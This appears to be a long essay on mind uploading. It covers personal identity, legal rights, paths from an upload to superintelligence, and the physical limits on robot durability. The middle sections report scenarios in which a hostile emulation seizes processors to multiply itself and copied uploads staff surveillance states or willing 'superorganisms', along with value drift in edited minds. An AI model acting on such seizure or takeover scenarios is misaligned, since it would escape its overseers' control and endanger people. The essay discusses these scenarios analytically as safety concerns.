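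Unlike the text of a novel, a person changes. After a year, robot B has learned Portuguese and robot A has divorced Anna's husband. If a token must match exactly, neither robot is still Anna, and Anna herself would have failed the same test every day of her life. If a looser match is enough, someone has to decide how loose it can be. A novel also survives when nobody reads its last copy, so Anna might survive as a file that nobody ever runs. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances just as a book can have many copies. He adds that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which assume that a mind is a concrete, particular thing.

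Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi treat the person as a concrete thing, and doubt that an upload could be the original person rather than a new being. To reach the computer, Anna would have to jump there from her brain without crossing the space between, which would be a very strange way for an object to move. Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location. They add that even an artificial neuron installed beside the original is 10 to 100 micrometres away from it, and that over a whole brain these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The total proves nothing, because no single thing travels that far, just as nobody travels 700 kilometres when a million people each take one step to the left. A better question is why a jump of a few micrometres should be safer than one of a metre. Schneider and Corabi can answer that it isn't, since they are pessimistic about gradual uploading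 for the same reasons.

| View | Brain destroyed, one robot | Original alive, one robot | Brain destroyed, two robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (Olson) | Anna dies | Only the original is Anna | Anna dies |
| Psychological, no branching | The robot is Anna | Neither is Anna | Neither is Anna |
| Psychological, same brain required | Anna dies | Only the original is Anna | Anna dies |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | The robot is Anna | Only the original is Anna | Neither is Anna |
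| Relation R (Parfit) | Anna has what matters | She has it to both | She has it to both, but is neither |
| Branching (Cerullo) | Anna continues as the robot | She continues as both | She continues as both |
| Type and token (Walker) | The robot is a token of Anna | Both are tokens | Both are tokens |
| New being (Schneider and Corabi) | Anna dies | Only the original is Anna | Anna dies |

Parfit's answer to the two-robot case is the most convincing of these for anyone who starts from a psychological theory. It is consistent with the logic of identity, and it explains why Anna has no reason to dread the second robot more than the first. But it doesn't show that relation R is all she should care about. People who want more than relation R from survival will probably side with Olson, or with Schneider and Corabi, and refuse the scan.

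### Whether going slowly helps

Chalmers is confident that gradual replacement is the safest form of uploading and reasonably confident that a person would survive it, but he would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan. He imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced with equivalent silicon circuits every month for 100 months. Dave surely survives the first month, and the second. If he is the same person after each step as before it, he is the same person at the end, when his brain is entirely silicon. Anyone who disagrees has to explain which step kills him, and this gets harder as the steps get smaller. If losing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing all of us without our knowledge.

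Chalmers admits that an opponent could say survival comes in degrees, so that Dave slowly fades out of existence. But he also argues that if Dave stays awake and no single replacement interrupts his experience, Dave has one stream of consciousness from beginning to end. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to think that there is one person throughout.

An unbroken stream of consciousness might be enough for a person to survive, but it can't be necessary. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and nobody thinks a different person wakes up. An essay from Carboncopies similarly argues that appeals to continuity of consciousness are hard to reconcile with how medicine treats real patients. But these patients keep the same brain, so although the operations show that a person can survive a pause, they don't show that a person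 can survive transfer by scanning.

Chalmers then imagines speeding up the procedure. If Dave would survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, minutes, or seconds. The limit is instant replacement of the whole brain, which is a destructive upload. Anyone who accepts that Dave survives the slow procedure therefore has reason to accept that he survives the fast one.

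But Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. After a harmless scan, the biological Dave is still there and the digital one seems to be somebody else. Destroying the biological Dave would not change the digital one, so it would still be somebody else. The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers leans towards thinking that the person survives but says he isn't certain.

Wiley and Koene think that preferring slow replacement is a mistake. To make the comparison fair, they assume that every method produces the same artificial brain, identical down to the last atom and made of billions of artificial neurons. In instantaneous replacement, an artificial neuron sits beside each biological one and learns its behaviour, and then someone flips a master switch to replace them all at once. Scan-and-copy builds an identical artificial brain across the room. They argue that neither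 the distance nor the speed could affect who the result is, so slow replacement and scan-and-copy must both preserve the person or both fail. Anyone who trusts only slow replacement has to name a speed at which survival suddenly ends, or accept that the faster the replacement, the less fully the person survives.

Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters because it changes what causes an object's later states. When an object persists, those states come largely from its own earlier states, which philosophers call immanent causation. If a garage replaces every part of a car over twenty years, the owner still has the same car, but if it replaces them all overnight, the owner has a new car of the same model. In the slow case, each new part works alongside the old ones long enough to become part of the original car.

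Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced in each unit, then after ten units there are 3 new parts and 97 old ones, so 97% of the causes of the object's next state are its own. (Weber prints this as 0.97%.) At five parts per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. If every part is replaced at once, the figure is zero, and Weber concludes that the original object has gone.

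The table applies this to Anna's brain, which has 86 billion neurons. Its last two columns give the share of her artificial neurons that have been in use for less than a second, and for less than a day, when the procedure ends.

| Time for the whole brain | Neurons replaced per second | In use for under a second | In use for under a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 270 | Under 0.001% | 0.03% |
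| 100 days | 10,000 | Under 0.001% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 1 million | 0.001% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 1.4 billion | 1.7% | 100% |
| 1 second | 86 billion | 100% | 100% |

On Weber's account, how quickly Anna's neurons can be replaced without ending her survival depends on how long an artificial neuron takes to become an established part of her brain. If it takes a second, the whole operation could be done in a minute with no more than 1.7% of her neurons unestablished at any time. If it takes a day, staying within the same 1.7% would require two months, and the 24-hour operation would leave all her neurons unestablished. Weber assumes only that the process takes some time. Without a way to measure that time, a surgeon could not use his theory to decide how fast to operate.

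Even with a measurement there would be a grey area, because the share of newcomers rises smoothly with speed. Weber accepts this and points out that cars and trees have the same grey area. Wiley and Koene object to such comparisons because everyone agrees that a heap of sand differs from a single grain, even if nobody can say where the heap ends, but people dispute whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. They can fairly ask for a reason to think the two differ, but Weber gives one, immanent causation, so the lack of a sharp boundary does not count against him.

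His reason will persuade only those who think that survival depends on a continuing brain. Parfit thought that any cause of relation R was enough, so he would have no reason to care how quickly the artificial neurons were installed. Still, on every view in the first table, slow replacement is at least as good for survival as a destructive scan, so Anna would do well to choose it if both were available and equally accurate.

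That advice is of limited use because nobody can perform either operation, and laboratories are much closer to achieving scan-and-copy. It also applies best to artificial neurons that stay inside the skull. Whether the separate computer in Moravec's operation would be Anna's old brain with new parts is much less clear, and on Olson's view she would die with her body. Weber notes that the standard biological view lets a person survive the replacement of the brain alone as long as the rest of the organism lives, which is little help to someone hoping to leave the organism behind.

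A gradual transfer doesn't prevent branching either. Once Anna's mind runs as a program, technicians could copy it into A and B the next morning, and the original contradiction would return.

### What people believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, roughly 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about whether someone survives having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 27.5% towards the view that the person survives. Opinion was more evenly divided on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. The rebuilt traveller has a biological brain, so doubts about whether a digital emulation would be conscious may explain part of the difference between the two results.

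Slightly different groups answered the two questions. All 1,785 people who completed the survey received the teletransporter question, but the organisers put the uploading question to only a random sixth of them. The others could choose to answer it, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented in the uploading results.

Philosophers' answers tend to follow their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 version of the survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view thought the teletransporter's passenger would survive, and 22% thought the passenger would die. Among those who favoured a biological view, the figures were 12% and 70%.

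People who preserve brains for a living are far more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 respondents whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival, with continuity of experience. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) leaned towards no and one was unsure. These answers probably skew towards optimism, like the rest of the survey. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation. An upload's claim to have survived is therefore no more reliable than its claim to be conscious.

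In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling. Taken literally, their answer means they would accept a 1% risk of dying now as readily as a 1% risk to an emulation two centuries away.

Studies of the general public that Sara Weaver and John Turri reported in 2018 bear more directly on Anna's two robots. Participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two different places at once, which most philosophers had assumed the ordinary idea of a person ruled out. A and B are still two robots, so the finding doesn't remove the contradiction, but it suggests that people don't always mean numerical identity when they call someone "the same person". They may be speaking more as Walker does about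 novels.

In a survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve of uploading morally. But moral approval is separate from belief in survival. Someone could believe that a person survives uploading and still think it wrong, or believe that it kills the person and still think adults should be free to choose it.

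### Consent, property and debts

A surgeon offering Anna a destructive scan could not describe the risk in the usual way, because it depends on which theory of personal identity is right. If a psychological theory is right, the scan is dangerous but she might survive it. If Olson is right, she would certainly die, and the machine with her memories would not be her. An honest surgeon would explain the disagreement and let her decide.

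Her decision should depend on what she has to lose. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the emulation would be conscious and, if it is, a 50% chance that it would be her. Even with flawless technology, she would then put her chance of surviving at 30%. Those odds are terrible for a healthy woman of forty, but they might appeal to someone with a week to live. If she waits until she has died and a team has preserved her brain, as current law requires, she gives up no remaining life.

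Surviving the transfer can also be bad for the person. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of running on a system controlled by someone who does not care about your interests, and say this is more worrying if the emulation really would be you. Anna therefore needs to know who will control the computer as well as whether she will wake up in it.

A harmless scan removes the danger of death but is likely to disappoint the person scanned. If Anna agrees to it in the hope of getting a robot body, the woman who gets up from the table will still have her old body. The robot will remember hoping for a new body and find that it has one.

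The woman and the robot would then have to settle who keeps Anna's name, house and marriage. Both would remember earning her money equally vividly. Chalmers thinks it natural that the biological original has the rights to possessions and friends, while the digital copy has some rights of its own. He finds this harder to justify if both have survived in the sense that matters.

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, treat identity as partly a social construction. In their view, an upload keeps a person's identity only if other people go on treating it as that person, much as Tibetan Buddhists recognise a child as the next Dalai Lama. This works well for names and property, which already depend on recognition. But it doesn't reassure Anna about the scan, because a court ruling that the robot owns her house would not make it true that she will wake up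 in the robot.

No court has yet had to rule on a case like this. The simplest rule would leave everything with Anna, the living original. Officials could easily identify her, and nobody could weaken a spouse's or creditor's claim by making copies. But the robot would wake with no property, despite remembering a lifetime of work. A fairer rule would require Anna to provide for the robot before the scan, as the law already requires parents to provide for their children. Splitting her property equally with her copies would be worse, because she could make nine copies, which would reduce her own share to a tenth and weaken her husband's claim.

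If the scan destroys Anna and leaves two robots, there is no original to favour, and her obligations become the harder problem. Under a no-branching clause, neither robot is Anna, so neither borrowed the money or committed the crime. A fraudster could then escape prison by having a destructive scan and being copied into two robots. On Walker's type-and-token account, which he developed with puzzles about legal and moral responsibility in mind, both robots are Anna, so both could be held responsible. That prevents the escape, but two conscious beings might each be punished in full for one offence.

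Debts are easier to handle, because company law already deals with legal persons that split. When a company divides under European Union rules, a creditor can often pursue the other successors if the one that took on the debt fails to pay. Under a similar rule, A, in Leeds, could have to pay Anna's mortgage if B defaulted, and no judge would have to decide which robot was Anna. Voting would need a different rule, because if every copy inherited Anna's vote, anyone who could afford enough robots could win an election.

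## How a transferred mind could become a superintelligence

An accurate upload of Anna would be as intelligent as she is. To become a superintelligence, it would have to change. Its owner could run it faster, copy it, or make edits that can be undone, none of which is possible with a living brain. Drugs and surgery can also alter a brain, but only crudely, and a surgeon can't restore it to its earlier state.

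These changes correspond to three kinds of superintelligence that Nick Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thought each kind could eventually lead to the others.

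### Running faster

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example, an emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Such speeds seem physically possible, since Bostrom estimated that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons. But the Fudan University team's human-scale brain model ran at 1/65 of a real brain's speed at best.

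Doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the computing it needs but leaves its memory needs about the same, according to a rule of thumb from the economist Robin Hanson that Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. Asimov Press estimates that a simple human-scale model would need 20,000 GPUs, so running it 1,000 times faster would take about 20 million. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, an emulation at human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million per subjective year. The faster emulation would cost the same per subjective year, but that money would be spent in under nine hours.

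Distance may limit an emulation's speed more than money does. A model that takes 10,000 steps per simulated second would have to finish each step in 100 nanoseconds to run at 1,000 times human speed. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 20 metres in that time. If the chips had to exchange spikes after every step, the whole computer would have to fit in a large room, and 20 million GPUs would not fit in one. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts emulations up to a thousand times faster than people. Emulations that fast would probably need a new kind of hardware.

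Speed alone might not produce a superintelligence. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would live through 83 years in a month, but somebody who could never follow advanced mathematics might still fail after a thousand subjective years of trying. Nobody knows whether a human mind could stay sane, or keep learning, for that long.

### A fast mind in a slow body

At that speed a subjective year passes in 8 hours and 46 minutes, but the robot's arm moves no faster than before. The table shows how long some ordinary events would seem to last.

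| Event | Real duration | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to a data centre 1,000 km away and back | 10 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Gap between images from a camera taking 30 a second | 33 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 33 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| Arm movement | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes |
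| Spoken sentence | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Battery charge | 2 hours | 20 hours | 83 days | 2.3 years |

To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup falling one metre would seem to take about 75 minutes, since the fall lasts about 0.45 seconds. Bostrom exaggerated a little when he imagined such an emulation watching a friend's dropped teacup fall over several hours.

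Extra thinking time would help with some physical tasks. If a robot took a second to fall over, a mind at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly 17 minutes to decide where to put its foot. But the motors would limit how quickly the foot could move, and ordinary software already corrects a robot's balance many times a second. If the mind ran in a data centre 1,000 kilometres from the robot, it would also have to wait at least ten subjective seconds for each reply, so it would be working with old information.

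Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world. Small bodies move faster. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, and to such a mind each beat would seem to last five seconds. But the robot that people fear is much larger than a fly. It would be more practical for the upload to think quickly between movements and slow to human speed while its body works.

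Physical work limits how much a transferred mind gains from thinking faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for thinking and 10 for building and testing parts. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the thinking to about two hours, but the project still takes just over ten days, about a tenth of the original time. If half the project is physical work, the same speed-up only halves the total time. A superintelligence that had to do everything through one robot would therefore gain much less from speed than one that only had to write software.

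### Copying and editing

Copying helps more with physical work, because each copy can have its own robot. It helps less with tasks that are hard to divide. In an example *Superintelligence 5* gives, one person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Ten copies of Anna would also share her gaps in knowledge, at least at first, unlike ten different people.

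Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a more efficient way to use copies. An employer regularly saves an emulation's state and chooses the save from when it was rested, undistracted and working at its best. For each short task, the employer runs a fresh copy from that save, then deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

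He also describes how editing could make the emulations themselves more capable. In his scenario, researchers make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation and give each a different education, or a software change that mimics a drug, an operation or a genetic difference. They test the results, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest. Shulman expects most software changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and their benefits could accumulate.

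This is a plausible way for an ordinary mind to become a quality superintelligence, because nobody has to understand why a change works. But useful changes may not exist, and the method needs very cheap computing. At $40,000 an hour each, a million copies would cost $40 billion an hour.

If computing did become that cheap, Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, and a group that accepted deletion could then outbid individuals who resisted it. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. The individuals would see that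 loss as a catastrophe, while the superorganisms could replace their dead with new copies and might consider the attack worthwhile.

This depends on the emulations not minding being deleted. Shulman points out that some people already hold views like Parfit's, on which losing one copy matters little if another survives. An employer would have a strong incentive to choose such people for uploading, whether or not their view is correct.

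### The case for starting with a human

Some researchers have argued that emulation would be a safer way to reach superintelligence than AI. An AI's developers have to give it good values and may fail, whereas an upload starts with a person's values. Salamon makes this case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Because emulations would be "a relatively known quantity", as Salamon puts it, people could plan safety measures before the technology arrived.

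Speed would also give a careful developer more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb, according to Salamon. If a project had the same lead in emulation, and its hardware ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design a safe AI. But experiments would not speed up with the mind. If training a test AI took a month, the emulated researchers would wait 83 subjective years for each result.

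Salamon thought that emulation would probably improve our chances, though she was unsure whether anyone could make it come before AI. She also thought it could not be a permanent alternative to AI, because emulated researchers could build an AGI faster than living researchers could.

Human values are also less reassuring when one person has enormous power. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. A dictator's upload could staff the army and the police with copies of itself. Shulman describes a state where such a copy watches each resident. Regularly replacing the copies from the same saved file would stop their loyalties from changing. He notes that the same system could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarianism. The outcome would depend on the person uploaded and on who controlled the file.

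Even a decent person might change in isolation. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a friend's shortest remark would seem to take many minutes, and a year-long court case would seem to take a thousand years. The upload would spend nearly all its time alone or with other fast minds, perhaps its own copies. Much of the restraint on powerful people comes from others who can notice what they are doing and object in time. No one has ever lived for centuries without that restraint, so we have no evidence about how well a person's values would last.

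Editing adds another danger. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once somebody starts altering them, and anyone trying to turn an ordinary mind into a superintelligence would have to alter it a great deal. To deal with changing values, Shulman proposes deleting copies after a limited time and restarting from the saved original. That works for a police force but works badly for a mind that is supposed to grow, because resetting it also erases whatever it learned. Competition could increase the danger, since a group that refused a risky but productive edit might lose to one that accepted it.

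The emulation might not have the original person's values even before any editing. Drugs and hormones can change someone's mood and judgement, so a model with slightly wrong rules for learning could produce a person who seems normal for an hour but whose personality changes over a month. If engineers trained artificial networks to fill gaps in the brain data, a change in values would be harder to rule out, because those parts would not be copied from a human brain.

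The research itself could also be harmful. Salamon lists hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three main inputs to emulation, and says all three would also speed up brain-like AI. A project that solved half the problem might publish useful discoveries about how brains learn without producing a trustworthy upload.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a discussion in which Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, partly because a team could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. This argument is convincing for mapping the connections between neurons, but much less so for working out the rules by which synapses change. A project would need those rules to build an upload that could learn, and they are also the part most likely to interest an AI company.

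The risk also depends on the order of discoveries. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, less confidently, that scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. Their first argument is now a reason for worry, because computing power has grown far faster than the ability to scan brains. By the time anybody has a good enough scan, the hardware to run many copies of it may already exist.

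Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger also depended on computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but a hostile emulation could seize the hardware it needs to multiply if processing power is easy to steal. They tentatively favoured open research and open-source software, but thought openness might be more dangerous if computers could not be made secure.

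### What the hardware's owner could do to the upload

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that AI developers should neither create systems that threaten people nor mistreat systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict when the system is an uploaded mind. Repeated testing, constant surveillance and regular resets might make a powerful copy of Anna safer for everyone else, but they would be a terrible way to treat her.

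A conscious upload would be unusually easy to abuse, and Chomanski (2022) says in *Sims and Vulnerability* that this problem has had too little attention. Whoever ran Anna's hardware could copy her without telling her, pause her for ten years, or edit her until she stopped objecting. Anyone who stole her file could do the same, and she might never find out. A very strong robot body would not protect her, because her mind would be in a data centre.

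Suppose an employer saves Anna's emulation at nine o'clock on a Tuesday when she is at her best, and uses that file for 10,000 one-hour tasks. Each copy believes it is starting an ordinary morning, and the employer deletes it at ten. Together the copies do more than a year of continuous work, but each remembers only its own hour of it, so none knows enough to complain. The emulation could be the efficient worker Shulman describes or an exploited one, depending on whether Anna agreed beforehand and still agreed when the hour ended.

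An owner could also save money by slowing an emulation down. Hanson reasoned that this would be worthwhile until memory became the main cost, and his middle estimate for the slowest emulations was one ten-billionth of human speed. Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds "looks a lot like dying". An emulation that had run at that rate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year.

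Researchers will emulate animals before people, so animals would face many of these risks first. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. A similar rule for people would give an upload the same protections as the person it came from, unless there was good evidence that it could not feel. It would forbid running most of Shulman's editing experiments without consent, which would block the fastest path from an upload to a superintelligence.

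### Which would come first

AI will probably reach superintelligence long before an upload could. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, and 2064 as Sandberg's median estimate for the technology. Neither date includes the time needed to make a human mind superintelligent.

Forecasts for AI are mostly earlier but vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND, an American research organisation. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing put AGI in the 2030s. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect it within one to four years. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

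The survey's date of 2047 is close to the optimistic date for emulation, so someone who trusted both might expect the two to arrive at about the same time. However, the survey dates from 2023, so I would give more weight to recent progress.

Its median estimate was also 13 years earlier than that of a survey done just one year before, which suggests that such answers are unstable.

Sarma and colleagues' report is a small piece of evidence that AI can help with research, since language models wrote most of the draft while human researchers directed and checked the work. The report names two developments that should make people rethink long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened, but the first is much closer than it was. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures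 the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

Over the same period, the best-known advance in emulation was a virtual fly that walked with a borrowed controller. AI is closer to its goal than emulation is, and would still be closer if AI progress slowed considerably. For an upload to come first, AI would probably have to stall for decades, or governments would have to stop AI development while allowing work on emulation to continue.

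AI could also make uploads possible sooner, though checking that an emulation learned the way the person had would still take months. If a superintelligent AI did much of the work, a superintelligence would already exist before the first upload, and any robot it controlled would have a mind that had never been human.

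## What could make a robotic mind hard to destroy

No known material is indestructible. Diamond is extremely hard, but it splits under a sharp blow and burns in air at around 800°C. Tungsten melts only at 3,422°C, but it is brittle at room temperature and weighs more than twice as much as steel. Armour steel is tougher than either, but armies have weapons that pierce it. A robot also can't be a solid block of metal, because it needs moving joints, sensors open to the outside, electronics, a supply of energy and a way to get rid of heat.

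A robot with a completely sealed body would overheat. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the Figure 03 robot has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts five hours at peak performance, so it uses about 460 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If a 60-kilogram robot used that much power inside a shell that let no heat out, and its parts stored heat about as well as aluminium, it would warm by about 30°C an hour. In two hours it would reach 80°C, close to the limit for much ordinary electronics. A real shell would leak some heat, but one that gave better protection from a fire outside would also make the robot overheat faster.

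Putting the mind on board would make this far worse. An emulated human brain would need at least 10,000 of the computers that humanoid robots now carry. At their maximum of 130 watts each, they would draw 1.3 megawatts and drain Figure's battery in about six seconds. Today's AI models need much less memory than an emulated brain, but the largest still run on racks of processors. For now, a very capable mind of either kind would run in a data centre, so armour on its robot would not protect the mind.

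### How long robots last

Andrew Philippides, a professor of biorobotics at the University of Sussex, told Farsight that somebody had once summed up the problem with giving AI a body as "batteries, batteries, batteries". McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last 8 to 12. Manufacturers are trying to keep robots working longer. Galbot rates its S1 for up to eight hours, and the robot changes its own battery, according to TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*. Agility Robotics wants its next humanoid to recharge quickly enough to work more than 20 hours a day, according to Ticong (2026) in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. All of these robots still need a charger or a stock of charged batteries, so a long power cut would stop them.

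Moving parts also wear out. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists worn joints, cable fatigue and failing seals among the limits on a humanoid's working life. Wires break if they bend often enough. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, that is about 230 days of continuous work.

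Overheating can stop a robot much sooner. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid stacked boxes successfully in five trials in a row, but its motors grew so hot in the sixth that the team had to reset it. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robots in another project, ASAP, overheated and were damaged while practising very fast movements. Hardware can also become less reliable during gentle work. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports that a robot playing tabletop games began making noticeably more hardware errors after about five and a half hours of continuous use. Over the whole study, faulty hardware caused 11 failures, and errors in perception or reasoning caused 9.

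Companies publish little about how often their humanoids break down. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes more than 1,250 hours of work at a car plant. It says the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure and mentions "minimal hardware failures", but gives no rate. Xiaomi says its humanoid's success rate at feeding nuts to a car assembly line rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months. That figure measures mistakes in the task, and Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows how often the robot needed servicing. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, relays a report that four of six AGIBOT humanoids completed a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai shop. One of the other two left the shop after it couldn't get around a full rubbish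 bin.

*小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住”* (程, 2026) describes a Beijing city government plan, issued in November 2026, that sets reliability targets for humanoid robots. By 2028, they should average more than 2,000 hours between failures and have a design life of over five years, and fewer than 10% of their main moving parts should fail each year. If failures came at random, a robot that averaged exactly 2,000 hours between them would have about a 1.3% chance of running non-stop for a year without a failure. Most failures would be repairable, but someone would have to repair the robot.

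### What radiation did at Fukushima

Robots have worked inside the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011. On 9 February 2017 the plant's owner, TEPCO, sent a cleaning robot into the containment vessel of reactor 2 to clear a path for a second, scorpion-shaped robot. After about two hours, the images from both its cameras filled with noise and darkened. The operators pulled the robot out before they lost control completely, as CBC News' *Radiation levels inside Fukushima too high for robot* (2017) reports.

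The robot's designers meant it to withstand 1,000 sieverts in total, and TEPCO estimated the radiation at 650 sieverts an hour. Two hours at that rate comes to 1,300 sieverts, so the robot seemed to have lasted slightly longer than its designers promised. Much of the coverage still gives this version, but it is wrong. In July 2017, TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017) reduced the estimate to about 80 grays an hour. (For gamma rays, grays and sieverts are roughly interchangeable.)

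TEPCO had estimated the radiation by counting the bright specks it produced in the camera images. To test the equipment, the team had lowered the minimum brightness for counting a speck, and then forgot to raise it again. It had also calibrated the method with cobalt-60, but the main source in the reactor was probably caesium-137, which produces more specks. At 80 grays an hour, the robot would have received about 160 grays in two hours, a sixth of its design limit. Unless it passed through spots with much higher radiation on the way, its cameras failed long before they should have.

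The scorpion entered a week later, and NEI Magazine reported that its mission failed because of a technical flaw. TEPCO later corrected the scorpion's radiation reading too, from 210 to about 70 grays an hour, because one of its four sensors consistently read too high. Both robots could still withstand far more radiation than a person, who at 80 grays an hour would receive a fatal dose in about four minutes.

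### Armour, lost limbs and self-repair

Electronics can withstand much more radiation than the cleaning robot's cameras. The RAD750, the processor in NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, tolerates 2,000 to 10,000 grays. At 80 grays an hour, it would last between one and five days. But it runs at no more than 200 megahertz, over ten times slower than the processor in a modern phone. Engineers could use such chips to control a robot's balance and motors, but not to run an emulated brain.

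Armour would also add weight. Covering a humanoid with a surface area of 1.8 square metres in one centimetre of steel would take about 140 kilograms of it. Steel that thick would stop most rifle bullets but not an anti-tank weapon. A 60-kilogram robot would then weigh 200 kilograms, and if its energy use rose in proportion, Figure's five hours of battery life would fall to an hour and a half. A bigger battery would add still more weight. The steel also couldn't cover the cameras or the gaps at the joints.

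A robot can keep working after damage by learning to move differently. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues reported that a six-legged robot with a broken leg could find a new way to walk in under two minutes. Before the damage, a computer had simulated thousands of gaits and recorded how well each worked. The damaged robot tried a promising gait and measured its speed. If the result was poor, it lowered its predictions for similar gaits and tried another. A humanoid that loses one of its two legs has far fewer other ways to move.

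Replacing the broken part is better still. At Columbia University, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that can do this to a limited extent (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). They count a robot as having a metabolism if it grows without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy, robots and robot parts.

The Truss Link is a robotic building block, a 28-centimetre bar that can extend to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three links can form a triangle, which can steer, and six can form a tetrahedron, which moves by toppling over. If the tetrahedron picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick, it moves about two-thirds faster down a slope.

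In one experiment, the seven-link robot replaced a "dead" link that served as its walking stick. It attached itself to a spare link, and the dead one contracted, released its magnets and rolled away. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and was walking again about six minutes after the experiment began. The team programs every link to detach this way when its battery runs low, so that a failed link doesn't hinder the rest of the robot.

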